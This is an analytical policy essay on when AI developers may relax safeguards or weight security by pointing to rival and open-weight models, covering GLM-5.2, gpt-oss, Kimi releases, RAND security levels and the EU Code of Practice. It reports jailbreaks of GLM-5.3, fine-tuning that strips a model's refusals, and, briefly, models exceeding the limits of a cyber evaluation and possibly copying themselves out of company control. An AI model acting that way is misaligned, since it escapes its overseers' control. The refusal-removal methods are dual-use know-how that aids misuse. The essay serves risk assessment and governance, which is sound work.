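A model with published weights is much easier to examine. For its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results. It then tested capability and safeguards separately. It found that GLM-5.2 was similar to a model from December 2025 in overall ability, but to one from February 2026 in cyber ability. An overall ranking can therefore understate a model's ability in the one field that a threshold covers.

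Results still depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. GLM-5.2's scores in mathematics were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. Its ExploitBench score was 21 per cent in CAISI's own report but 24 per cent in the later joint report on Kimi K3. A difference of a few points between two models could easily come from how testers ran the test.

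Other people may also make published weights more capable. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from further training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Anyone with enough skill and computing power could also train the published GLM-5.2 further, so a test of the original gives a minimum for what its weights can do.

Even CAISI's report does not show whether GLM-5.2 has crossed Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons, which is about whether a science graduate could make a weapon with the model's help. The report's biology safeguards test measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The result therefore helps to show only that the model's safeguards are weak.

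### Whether the rival's safeguards are weaker

How strong a model's safeguards look can depend on the test. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a public jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks with no obviously malicious purpose. A developer would have to decide which kind of request matters more before calling these safeguards weaker than its own.

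In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found a clearer difference in safeguards. They got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques that did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the comparison favours Claude, so independent confirmation would be useful. But the finding is plausible, given how readily GLM-5.2 helped with attacks in CAISI's tests. And since anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals, a developer can be fairly confident of the difference even without precise figures.

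The same evidence supports a weaker conclusion about what GLM-5.3 can do. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in Irregular's tests. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but it still trailed the leading models. It falls well short of showing that GLM-5.3 has reached OpenAI's Critical level, which Astra crossed. OpenAI could reasonably say that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weaker than Astra's, but not that the two models are equivalent.

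With a closed rival, the more likely mistake is to miss safeguards that exist. In 2025, Opus 4's protections included real-time filters, later analysis of conversations, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and threat information from outside partners. A competitor sending test questions would have seen only the filters at work.

Anthropic also designed the filters narrowly, to stop extended help with a weapons project rather than to block single facts that are easy to find, such as the chemical formula for sarin. A tester who got the formula might have concluded that Opus 4 was poorly guarded. Williams and colleagues add that companies may keep some safeguards confidential, and that different techniques can protect equally well. They doubt that companies can reliably compare safeguards, because companies seem to lack rigorous methods for evaluating their own.

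### Whether relaxing would raise the total risk

A rival's model matters to this judgment mainly when the risk is misuse. In that case, the judgment depends on how attackers behave, which no benchmark measures. The developer also has to work out which safeguards it could reduce and by how much.

A developer that misjudges a rival's capability will also misjudge how many attacks its own safeguards prevent. In the earlier example where 95 per cent of blocked users switch, a developer that trusted a rival's inflated scores might think its safeguards prevented only 0.045 successful attacks a year when the true figure was 0.387.

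The developer might never discover its mistake, because dropping the safeguards would lead to about one more successful attack every two and a half years. That increase is too small to notice quickly or trace to the decision.

### How much a positive result proves

Suppose 20 of 100 rival models at roughly this level have crossed a threshold, and a test flags 80 per cent of the models that have crossed and 20 per cent of those that have not. It will flag 16 of the 20 that have crossed and 16 of the 80 that have not. Half of the 32 flagged models have not crossed, so a developer that relaxed its safeguards after a positive result would be wrong about the rival half the time.

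How often a positive result is right depends heavily on the proportion of models that have already crossed the threshold. If 50 of the 100 models had crossed, a positive result from the same test would be right 80 per cent of the time. The developer has to estimate that proportion before it tests, and a company that wants to relax its own threshold will be tempted to estimate high.

Running more tests of different kinds can help. In the original example, a second positive result from an equally accurate test raises the chance that the rival has crossed from 50 to 80 per cent, and a third raises it to 94. This works only if the tests go wrong for unrelated reasons. If the rival's model had seen the answers to all three, the second and third results would add very little.

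A developer could also use a different kind of test. The table keeps the assumption that 20 per cent of models have crossed.

| Test | Crossed models it catches | Other models it wrongly flags | Chance of having crossed if flagged | Chance of having crossed if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Designed to miss very little | 98% | 50% | 33% | 1% |
| Designed to avoid false alarms | 50% | 1% | 93% | 11% |

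The test that misses very little is the right one for a developer's own model. If it does not flag the model, there is only a 1 per cent chance that the model has crossed the threshold. Its many false alarms only lead the developer to add protections the model may not need, as Anthropic may have done with Opus 4.

The same test is a bad basis for relaxing safeguards in response to a rival, because two thirds of the models it flags have not crossed the threshold. For that purpose, the developer needs the test that avoids false alarms, even though it misses half of the models that have crossed. When Anthropic announced Opus 4 in May 2025, it said only that it could not yet rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. A competitor might have misread this as an admission that it had.

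The same score can count as crossing the threshold for a developer's own model but not for a rival's, because the developer uses the first result to decide whether its model needs safeguards and the second to decide whether it can relax them. The two standards are consistent, since in both cases the developer keeps its safeguards until it has strong evidence that it can do without them.

### Who gains from each mistake

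If a developer overestimates a rival's capability or underestimates the rival's safeguards, it can save money, annoy fewer customers and release sooner. Attackers also benefit, and the public bears the added risk. If the developer makes the opposite mistakes, it pays for safeguards that do little, and its legitimate users face unnecessary refusals.

Anthropic has a duty to delay when it has a clear lead, and overestimating competitors could also free it from that duty. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overrate their own safety measures and underrate their competitors', and that commercial pressure could make this worse. This can happen without dishonesty, because staff who hope for a particular answer may stop testing when they get it.

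Some biases weigh against relaxing a threshold. A developer knows how to get the best out of its own model and may get less out of a rival's, so its tests could make the rival's model look weaker than it is. The developer is more likely to overestimate that model when relying on the rival's publicity.

Government testers have interests too. CAISI is part of the standards agency NIST, and its official duties include helping to ensure American dominance of international AI standards. According to NIST, the Commerce Secretary said CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek's models was "clear that American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. If politics influenced its work, CAISI might underrate both the capability and the safeguards of Chinese models. Underrating capability would give American developers less reason to relax their own thresholds, while underrating safeguards would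 give them more. CAISI chooses its tests in advance and publishes its methods, which makes either bias easier to detect, but outsiders cannot rerun its private tests.

### Independent confirmation

A developer could agree to relax only after an outside body had confirmed the first two judgments. For open-weight models, this need not take long. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, according to Fasano and colleagues. Confirming uplift would be slower because it requires trials with people. NIST is taking comments on a draft guide to evaluating uplift until 22 February 2027, so a confirmation before then could not rely on a finished version.

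Closed models are harder to check because someone has to persuade their developers to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, and Williams and colleagues think such collaborations could help with these assessments. A company that takes part can loosen its filters for the tester and explain safeguards that outsiders would not notice. But the careless developers whose models most need checking may refuse. Anthropic could test GLM-5.3 without Z.ai's permission only because Z.ai had published the weights.

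Independent assessors could check the rival's model instead. OpenAI values outside testing partly as protection against "self-confirmation". However, the company that owns the model usually decides what the assessors see. The Frontier Model Forum says its members choose when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them. A company could use such a review to support claims about its own model, but it cannot order a review of a rival's.

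Tests with weakened safeguards can also be dangerous. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two of its outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a cyber evaluation. More outside testing of closed models would mean more versions running with lowered safeguards.

Any confirmation should at least let readers judge how good the test was. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment needs to disclose: the system tested, the tools it could use, the methods for bringing out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. OpenAI wrote this list for tests of frontier models in general, but it could follow it if it ever used its clause on rivals. It could also publish the test, and the score that would count as crossing the threshold, before the rival released its model, which would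 make it much harder to choose a convenient benchmark afterwards.

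## Open-weight models as the comparison in release decisions

Developers can test an open-weight model more thoroughly than a closed rival, and nobody can recall it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that people can copy published weights, pass them on and run them on private systems that no one monitors. The developer of a closed rival might tighten its filters later, but the developer of an open model can't add a safeguard to copies that people already have, and users can train away the model's refusals.

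This makes open weights the strongest case for the argument that guarding an ability achieves little once people can get it elsewhere.

The clearest uses of the argument come from developers deciding whether to publish their own weights. Their decision is riskier than a closed developer's because they cannot take the weights back if the comparison turns out to be wrong. A closed developer that loosens a filter because of an open model can tighten it again.

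### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

The main precedent is OpenAI's release of two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examined how dangerous the larger model could become if someone deliberately trained it for harm, and whether it would then be more dangerous than models people could already download. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests, which is a poor measure of the risk from a model whose refusals an attacker can remove.

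The OpenAI researchers simulated a skilled attacker who had at least a million dollars' worth of computing time but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model less capable. They then trained one version further in biology and another in hacking.

OpenAI compared these versions of gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its High threshold, and with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). The comparison with o3 helped to show whether gpt-oss was dangerous in absolute terms, while the other comparisons showed what its release would add to the open models already available. OpenAI gave added harm more weight than in its previous releases because it could do so little once the weights were public.

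The biology results below combine the study with OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which supplies some of the expert scores.

| Biology test | gpt-oss after harmful training, compared with other models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 | Below the experts' consensus score of 80% |
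| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Below o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Below the expert score of 54% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | Below o3, above all three open models | Below the 36.4% that marks the top fifth of experts |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Below o3, about level with all three open models | Above the expert score of about 20% |
| Four outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio | Similar to o3 on average, 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Not reported as a group |

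The hacking version did worse, scoring three percentage points below o3 on professional-level security puzzles. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided, although OpenAI rated four of them as easy. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker might manage that many when searching public code for flaws, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention. Training helped little, partly because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Its mistakes were mostly general, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early.

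OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High threshold in either field, even after the harmful training. OpenAI also found that at least one existing open model came close to the specially trained gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. The release therefore passed both an absolute test and a marginal one. Wallace and colleagues called the added risk small and said their findings contributed to the decision to release.

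The comparison with open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. The researchers trained gpt-oss, their own model, for harm but did not do the same to the Chinese models, most of which also had no web browser. An attacker could therefore have got more out of the Chinese models than these tests did. The finding about gpt-oss's absolute capability is less secure because, as the researchers acknowledged, their training data was limited and their tools were simple. A determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss too.

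Three outside reviewers examined the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. One of the reviewers, METR (2025), noted that it had not assessed the merits of releasing the weights. OpenAI alone made that judgement, and the think tank CFG objects that developers still have no shared standard for making it.

### Two releases in 2026

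Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used a similar argument for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that neither model was at the frontier, so the main question was whether publishing them would add material risk beyond what existing open models already posed.

Thinking Machines ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking and remained comparable to existing open models. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk, partly because defenders were already dealing with models at least as capable.

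The company called such a finding "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling might make an existing ability easier to use, since the model handles images and audio and is easy to customise. This improves on comparing test scores alone. But the post gives no scores and does not name the open models in the comparison, so readers can't check how close the result was. Thinking Machines relied mainly on the comparison, whereas OpenAI had also relied on an absolute threshold that gpt-oss did not reach. Thinking Machines has promised a fuller framework that will include conditions for stopping.

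Moonshot AI reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It did this even though the new model shares a base with Kimi K3, whose weights were already public, so it could have argued that removing the ability would achieve little. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of how it reduced the ability unusually frank for a product launch.

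Someone could try to train the ability back in. When Maier wrote, nobody outside the company could check the results because it had not yet released the weights. Still, the example shows that a developer can release a generally stronger model without making it stronger in the most dangerous field.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The usual way to measure the gap is to find the first closed model that scored as well as the open one and count the time between their releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with a general index of ability. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

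The table adds results from the British and American government institutes and from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, including Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Source | Field | Open model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Ergo | 177 days |
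| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | General | Best at the time | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on long attacks |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI earlier tested open models released between January and September 2025 and found a gap in cyber ability of 6 to 10 months. The gap seems to have narrowed since, but Barry's figure is a reason not to assume it is still shrinking.

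There is much less evidence for biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that SaferAI set. This suggests that open models are close behind in biology, but one evaluation can't establish how many months behind they are, or whether a novice could use the answers to do laboratory work.

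These gaps show how long a closed developer's safeguards might keep restricting access to an ability that no open model has. OpenAI released Astra, which had crossed its Critical threshold for cyberattacks, on 3 September 2026. If open models trail by four to seven months in this field, one with similar ability could appear between January and April 2027. AISI warns against relying on this projection, because its results do not show whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that the best closed models made in April. Until an open model has similar cyber ability, OpenAI cannot justify weaker cyber safeguards by pointing to open models, even if their general capabilities are close.

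### Why a general index can mislead

A general index averages many abilities, while a capability threshold concerns one. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on one set of competition mathematics problems and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5, both too close to the maximum for the test to show how far apart the models were. On graduate-level science questions, they scored 91.4 and 92.9. But on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

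An index can therefore make an open model seem closer to the frontier than it is in the field that matters. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when its weights came out, but it scored 32.2 per cent in the joint British and American cyber assessment, while the best American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

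The error can also go the other way. For example, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber capability than in general capability. Developers can widen such differences on purpose, as Moonshot did when it made Kimi K3.1 Pro better at most things and worse at writing attacks.

Even within one kind of work, how two models compare can depend heavily on the test. In results that Amazon (2026) published for Ergo and other models, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Claude Fable 5.2 on one software benchmark, 77.9 to 75.2, but scored only about half as high as Fable on a scientific computing benchmark, 35.7 to 70.2. A developer could therefore pick whichever result supports the decision it prefers, citing the first to justify publishing weights or the second to justify keeping its filters.

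Tests also become less useful as models improve. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to use one set of benchmarks for models of every period, because each benchmark reflects the time when it was designed. An old test that every good model now passes will show no gap between them. For a release decision, the comparison should use a test of the dangerous ability that is still hard enough to separate the models.

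### When each release becomes the next baseline

When a developer publishes a model because similar ones already exist, the next developer can cite that model too. This is the ratchet described earlier, except that nobody can withdraw open weights once they are released. Wallace and colleagues warned that, under their own method, a series of open releases could bring the frontier to High or Critical levels without any single release making a clear jump. They advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

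A strict version of the rule would avoid this problem. If every developer published only models that were no better than the best open model at anything dangerous, the danger from open models would not rise. It rises when a developer ignores the rule or the rule permits small improvements.

OpenAI's test allowed a new model to improve somewhat on existing open models, because it required only that another open model do about as well on most of the evaluations. Suppose there are five evaluations, and each new open model matches the best open score on four and beats it by 5 points on the fifth. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds nothing on most evaluations. But if the improvements are spread evenly, the best open score on every evaluation will have risen by 20 points after twenty releases.

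Mistakes also raise the baseline, because a published model becomes part of it even if the model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought.

The gpt-oss documents show part of such a chain. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the harmfully trained version of gpt-oss generally did better. Before OpenAI had finished its assessment, other companies released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI wrote in the model card that these models had advanced far enough that gpt-oss no longer significantly moved the frontier. Their release therefore strengthened the case for releasing gpt-oss while it was still being assessed. OpenAI might have released gpt-oss anyway, since it was still below the High threshold.

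After August 2025, other developers could cite gpt-oss itself as an open model for comparison. Thinking Machines borrowed the idea of harmful training from OpenAI's study and compared Inkling with the open models of 2026, but it is not clear whether those included gpt-oss.

The baseline rose in the meantime. In August 2025, none of the models OpenAI tested could complete even an easy simulated network attack unaided. By July 2026, Kimi K3 could occasionally complete a 32-step attack set by UK AISI and CAISI, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but a model described as "adding little" to existing open models could be much more dangerous in 2026 than in 2025.

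A fixed limit would stop the climb, at least among developers who respected it. A developer could promise not to publish any model that reaches the High threshold after harmful training, whatever people can already download. But if a less careful company published such a model first, the careful developer would have to keep all its comparable models private, perhaps for years, and leave open releases at that level to the company that ignored the limit. This would prevent little misuse while the careful developer's models were no better than the one already published.

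Even so, a developer would do better to keep the fixed limit and make any exceptions openly, because it would then have to justify releasing a model it admits is dangerous.

### Openness, defenders and filtered data

Open models have benefits that a comparison of dangers leaves out. AISI notes that companies can run them privately, adapt them and rely on them without fearing that a provider will change or withdraw them. Thinking Machines adds that without strong open models, a few companies would hold most of the expertise in training AI. Researchers also learned how easily a model's refusals can be removed, largely because they could study the weights directly.

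These are good reasons to accept some risk, but they don't show that the risk is small. Also, if a new open model adds little danger because people can already download something similar, it may add little benefit for the same reason. A developer that claims a large benefit and no added danger should be able to say what people can do with its model that they couldn't do before, and why that wouldn't help an attacker.

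A new model might be cheaper than existing open-weight models, work in more languages or come from a supplier that customers trust more. None of these advantages makes anyone better at designing a weapon, though a lower price can help attackers too.

The reply that defenders also get access to the models is stronger in cybersecurity. The winners of an American government competition had trained a model to find and repair software flaws, and OpenAI used gpt-oss to make classifiers that screen for unsafe content. But Thinking Machines is unsure who gains more overall, because attackers can use the same models on the many systems that nobody has fixed yet.

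Defenders don't always need public weights. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could prepare. Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages, first to selected users and then to the public under monitoring, and publishing weights only if the evidence supports it. It also suggests letting people train a model that stays on the company's servers, where the company can still watch for abuse and cut users off. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this idea because it sells such a service, but the reasoning is sound. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiers of release linked to safety instead of a simple choice between open and closed.

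The current gap of several months gives defenders time to use such access. A developer that published a frontier model's weights immediately would eliminate that gap.

A third reply is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that the model may lack it even if a user removes the refusals. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's data and roughly halved several biology datasets. But gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way.

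Thinking Machines is more hopeful about filtering, citing later work in which removing individual documents lowered scores on tests of harmful ability and left unrelated skills intact. It suspects this is possible in biology because much of the knowledge consists of particular experimental findings, which a model can't easily work out for itself. By the same reasoning, filtering is less promising for hacking, which draws heavily on ordinary programming skill. A capable model might also work out what its developers removed, and a determined user could supply the missing documents.

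If filtering works, it is most valuable for a model that would otherwise become the most dangerous one available, because removing knowledge that no open model has keeps the baseline from rising. Filtering prevents little when an older open model already has the knowledge.

### What "available" should mean

A model can be free to download but still impractical for most people to run. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, and the larger one needs a single specialised chip with 80 gigabytes. TrustList's *Ergo launch* lists the most compact version of Ergo at 626 gigabytes, so a user would need at least eight such chips just to hold it. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a report that it was unclear how easy the model would be to run at first, because Amazon had optimised it for its own chips.

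Most users can avoid this problem by renting access to a model. Amazon charges $1 for every million tokens (word fragments) that a user sends to Ergo and $3 for every million it produces. Open models can also be much cheaper than closed ones of similar ability. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A company that hosts an open-weight model can refuse requests or close accounts, which restores some of the control lost by publishing the weights. An attacker who wants to avoid this has to find a careless host or run the model privately. So a model that only a hosting company can run is less available to criminals than one that fits on a laptop, even if the weights of both are public.

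The skill required depends on what the attacker wants. Removing refusals takes some expertise, but only one person has to do it, because anyone can then download the result. CFG reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals have appeared since its release. Training a model to be better at a dangerous task is much harder, as the budget in OpenAI's study suggests. A novice can therefore easily get an open model that answers everything, but can't easily get one that an expert has trained for a dangerous task.

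The spread of Chinese open models among American companies suggests that ordinary adoption has become easy. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) describes them as a cheaper alternative that could weaken the American bet on frontier models. According to Cloutier and colleagues, hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's models so profitable. They also report that Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, now processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's developer service processed at the end of March.

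That total covers all of Fireworks' customers and models, so it does not show how much of the use is American or how much involves Chinese models. But it shows that businesses can switch to open models at very large scale without running the hardware themselves. By contrast, R1 was only 130 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's measure, but few people found it good enough for serious work, so a short gap on an index did not mean that users could replace a closed model with it.

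Businesses are also a poor guide to what attackers can do. They employ engineers, can rent from reputable hosts, and quickly notice if a model writes bad code. Someone trying to make a weapon may work alone, want to avoid being watched, and have no safe way to tell whether the model's advice is right.

The standard for calling a capability "available" should therefore depend on whom the threshold is about. If a threshold concerns helping novices make known weapons, a developer should show that a novice could find the open model, get it to answer, afford to use it and get equally good practical help from it. If it concerns helping well-funded experts, public weights may be enough, because they can buy the chips and do the training themselves.

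## Whether to relax the protection of model weights when similar weights are public

Developers also have to protect the weights of closed models from theft and leaks, which is called weight security. Someone who copies a model's weights can run it without filters, monitoring or an account that the company could close. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that a thief also avoids the cost of training. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but running a model of that kind costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens.

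RAND describes five levels of security, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the one before.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multi-factor login, basic encryption |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
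| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, except when serving users |

RAND expects security level 4 to require much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than level 3. Some of the experts it interviewed thought only "the low tens" of people should have access to the weights, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical.

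### What a thief gains

RAND sees no value in guarding copies of a model that is already public. The case for relaxing weight security extends this to closed models that are only similar to a public one, because a thief who could have downloaded something nearly as good gains only the difference in capability.

Suppose better security would cut the yearly chance of theft from 10 to 2 per cent. A thief could do 100 units of harm with the closed model and 95 with the best open-weight one. The better security then prevents, on average,

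(0.10 − 0.02) × (100 − 95) = 0.4

units of harm a year. Without the open model, it would prevent 8. If the security is costly and slows research, the company could probably do more good by spending the money on something else.

The 10 per cent is the hardest of these figures to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although RAND counts at least one case of a leading model leaking. The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that theft is rare, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the public never hears of most attacks by well-resourced states.

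Some developers also argue against adopting the highest security levels because the people a model would help most are often the least able to steal it. Google uses this argument to recommend only "level 2+" for models that could help people with few resources make weapons. Level 2+ is RAND's level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Similarly, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard in May 2025, partly because would-be weapon-makers were more likely to get unguarded access through a jailbreak than through theft. But weapon-makers could use a model that someone else stole. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and distribute it widely.

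### Google's provision

Google recommends security level 2+ for models that cross its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that could replace any of Google's teams of AI researchers. Google may adjust these levels if a model's abilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of publicly available models with weaker security, because the benefit of higher security would be limited.

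"Publicly available" seems to include a rival's closed model that anyone can use but nobody can download. The argument from the thief's gain is much weaker there, because the thief still has to steal the weights. Suppose a thief tries to steal two equally useful closed models, with a 10 per cent chance of getting the rival's and a 2 per cent chance of getting Google's. If the attempts are independent, the thief has an 11.8 per cent chance of getting at least one, which rises to 19 per cent if Google relaxes its security to match the rival's. That increase of 7.2 points is nearly as large as the 8 points that relaxing would add if the rival's model did not exist.

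Google can also accept weaker security without adjusting its recommendation. When deciding whether to go ahead with a model, it may judge the model's security adequate if it is at least as strong as what other developers apply to similar models. Google doesn't have to show that stronger security would achieve little. If every developer used this test, they could all keep their security weak and justify it by pointing to one another.

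### The European exemption

The European rule is stricter. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories include Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Commitment 6 of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to protect their most advanced models well enough to keep the risks from theft and leaks acceptable. It exempts a model if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose parameters are "publicly available for download".

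Under this test, a company can relax protection of its weights only if a single open model is better than its own. A closed rival doesn't count, even if it is poorly guarded, and neither does an open model that only matches the company's. The company also can't cite one open model that is better at biology and another that is better at hacking.

The Code does not say whether the company's model must be inferior in every respect or only overall. The stricter reading fits the text better, because the Code asks signatories to interpret it in light of its aim of reducing systemic risks, and a model that is bad at biology can still be just as useful to a thief who wants it for hacking.

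The Code also doesn't set a procedure for proving that a model is inferior. A company could borrow one from the Code's rules on "similarly safe or safer" models, which allow a developer to skip some checks on a model that closely resembles one already assessed. Under those rules, the developer runs quick benchmarks of general ability and of each dangerous ability. The new model must not score more than negligibly higher on any of them, and the developer must leave a margin for uncertainty. To use the Commitment 6 exemption, a company would need its model to score lower, not merely the same. It could choose what to test from the Code's list of 14 kinds of capability, which includes cyberattacks, weapons, automating AI research and evading human oversight.

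The company would also have to choose the right version of its model, because the Code compares single versions. A released version might score badly only because it refuses questions, and a thief might take a version without safeguards from the company's servers.

The Code does not require anyone to approve the exemption in advance, but the company must keep track of its key risk decisions and be able to show the Commission's AI Office, on request, that it is following the Code.

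METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might put this into its own policy. It repeats the exemption almost word for word. Where the exemption doesn't apply, it calls for RAND's level 3 before the company develops a model that reaches a dangerous level in any one of three areas: cyberattacks, weapons or AI research.

### What the comparison can miss

A company can loosen its biology filter while keeping its cyber filter strict, but it cannot protect weights separately for each subject, because anyone who steals them gets all of the model's abilities. When deciding whether to relax weight security, the company therefore has to consider the field in which its model is furthest ahead of open models.

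The developer of an open model may try to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. A company that never meant to publish its model may not have done this, so stolen weights may also contain dangerous knowledge that the public weights lack.

Two models with the same test scores can also differ in what they offer a researcher. RAND notes that a thief might work out a model's design from the structure of its weights, and a rival could use stolen weights as a starting point for further training. The know-how behind a model is a separate target. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes it as spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and says that a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. Relaxing the protection of the weights alone would not expose this know-how, but relaxing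 controls that protect both, such as staff vetting or network security, could expose it and help a rival build abilities that no public model has.

Weight security guards against more than theft. An intruder might secretly alter a model that thousands of businesses use, or the model might copy itself out of the company's control. Neither is less harmful when similar weights are public.

Security also takes a long time to build. RAND expects some measures for the highest security levels to take years, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the same of securing facilities and hardware supply chains. A company that relaxes its protection because its current model is unremarkable may therefore be unable to protect the next one.

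Suppose the company in the earlier calculation drops its better security now and needs 18 months to restore it. Its next model arrives in six months and would let a thief do 40 units more harm than any open model. Dropping the security adds an expected 0.2 units of harm (0.08 × 5 × 0.5) in the first six months and 3.2 units (0.08 × 40) in the following year.

The same problem can arise while a company trains a single model. A future frontier model is worse than the best open model early in training and overtakes it later, so the European exemption can end during training. A company that had waited until then to build its security would have to stop training or break its commitment.

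A company can still guard some older models less strictly than its newest. Some measures apply to only one model and are easy to restore, such as limits on which researchers may work directly with its weights. If an older model is worse than a public one at everything dangerous, lifting those limits helps researchers and gives a thief almost nothing. The company should be much slower to relax measures that also protect its other models.

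### Starting from the attacker

In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic instead bases the level of security on who might steal the weights. For models that automate AI research, it recommends defending against the strongest plausible attackers "not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime", which it expects to mean roughly RAND's level 4. Developers and states bound by such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights, presumably because a thief among them would have to handle the stolen model as carefully as its owner did.

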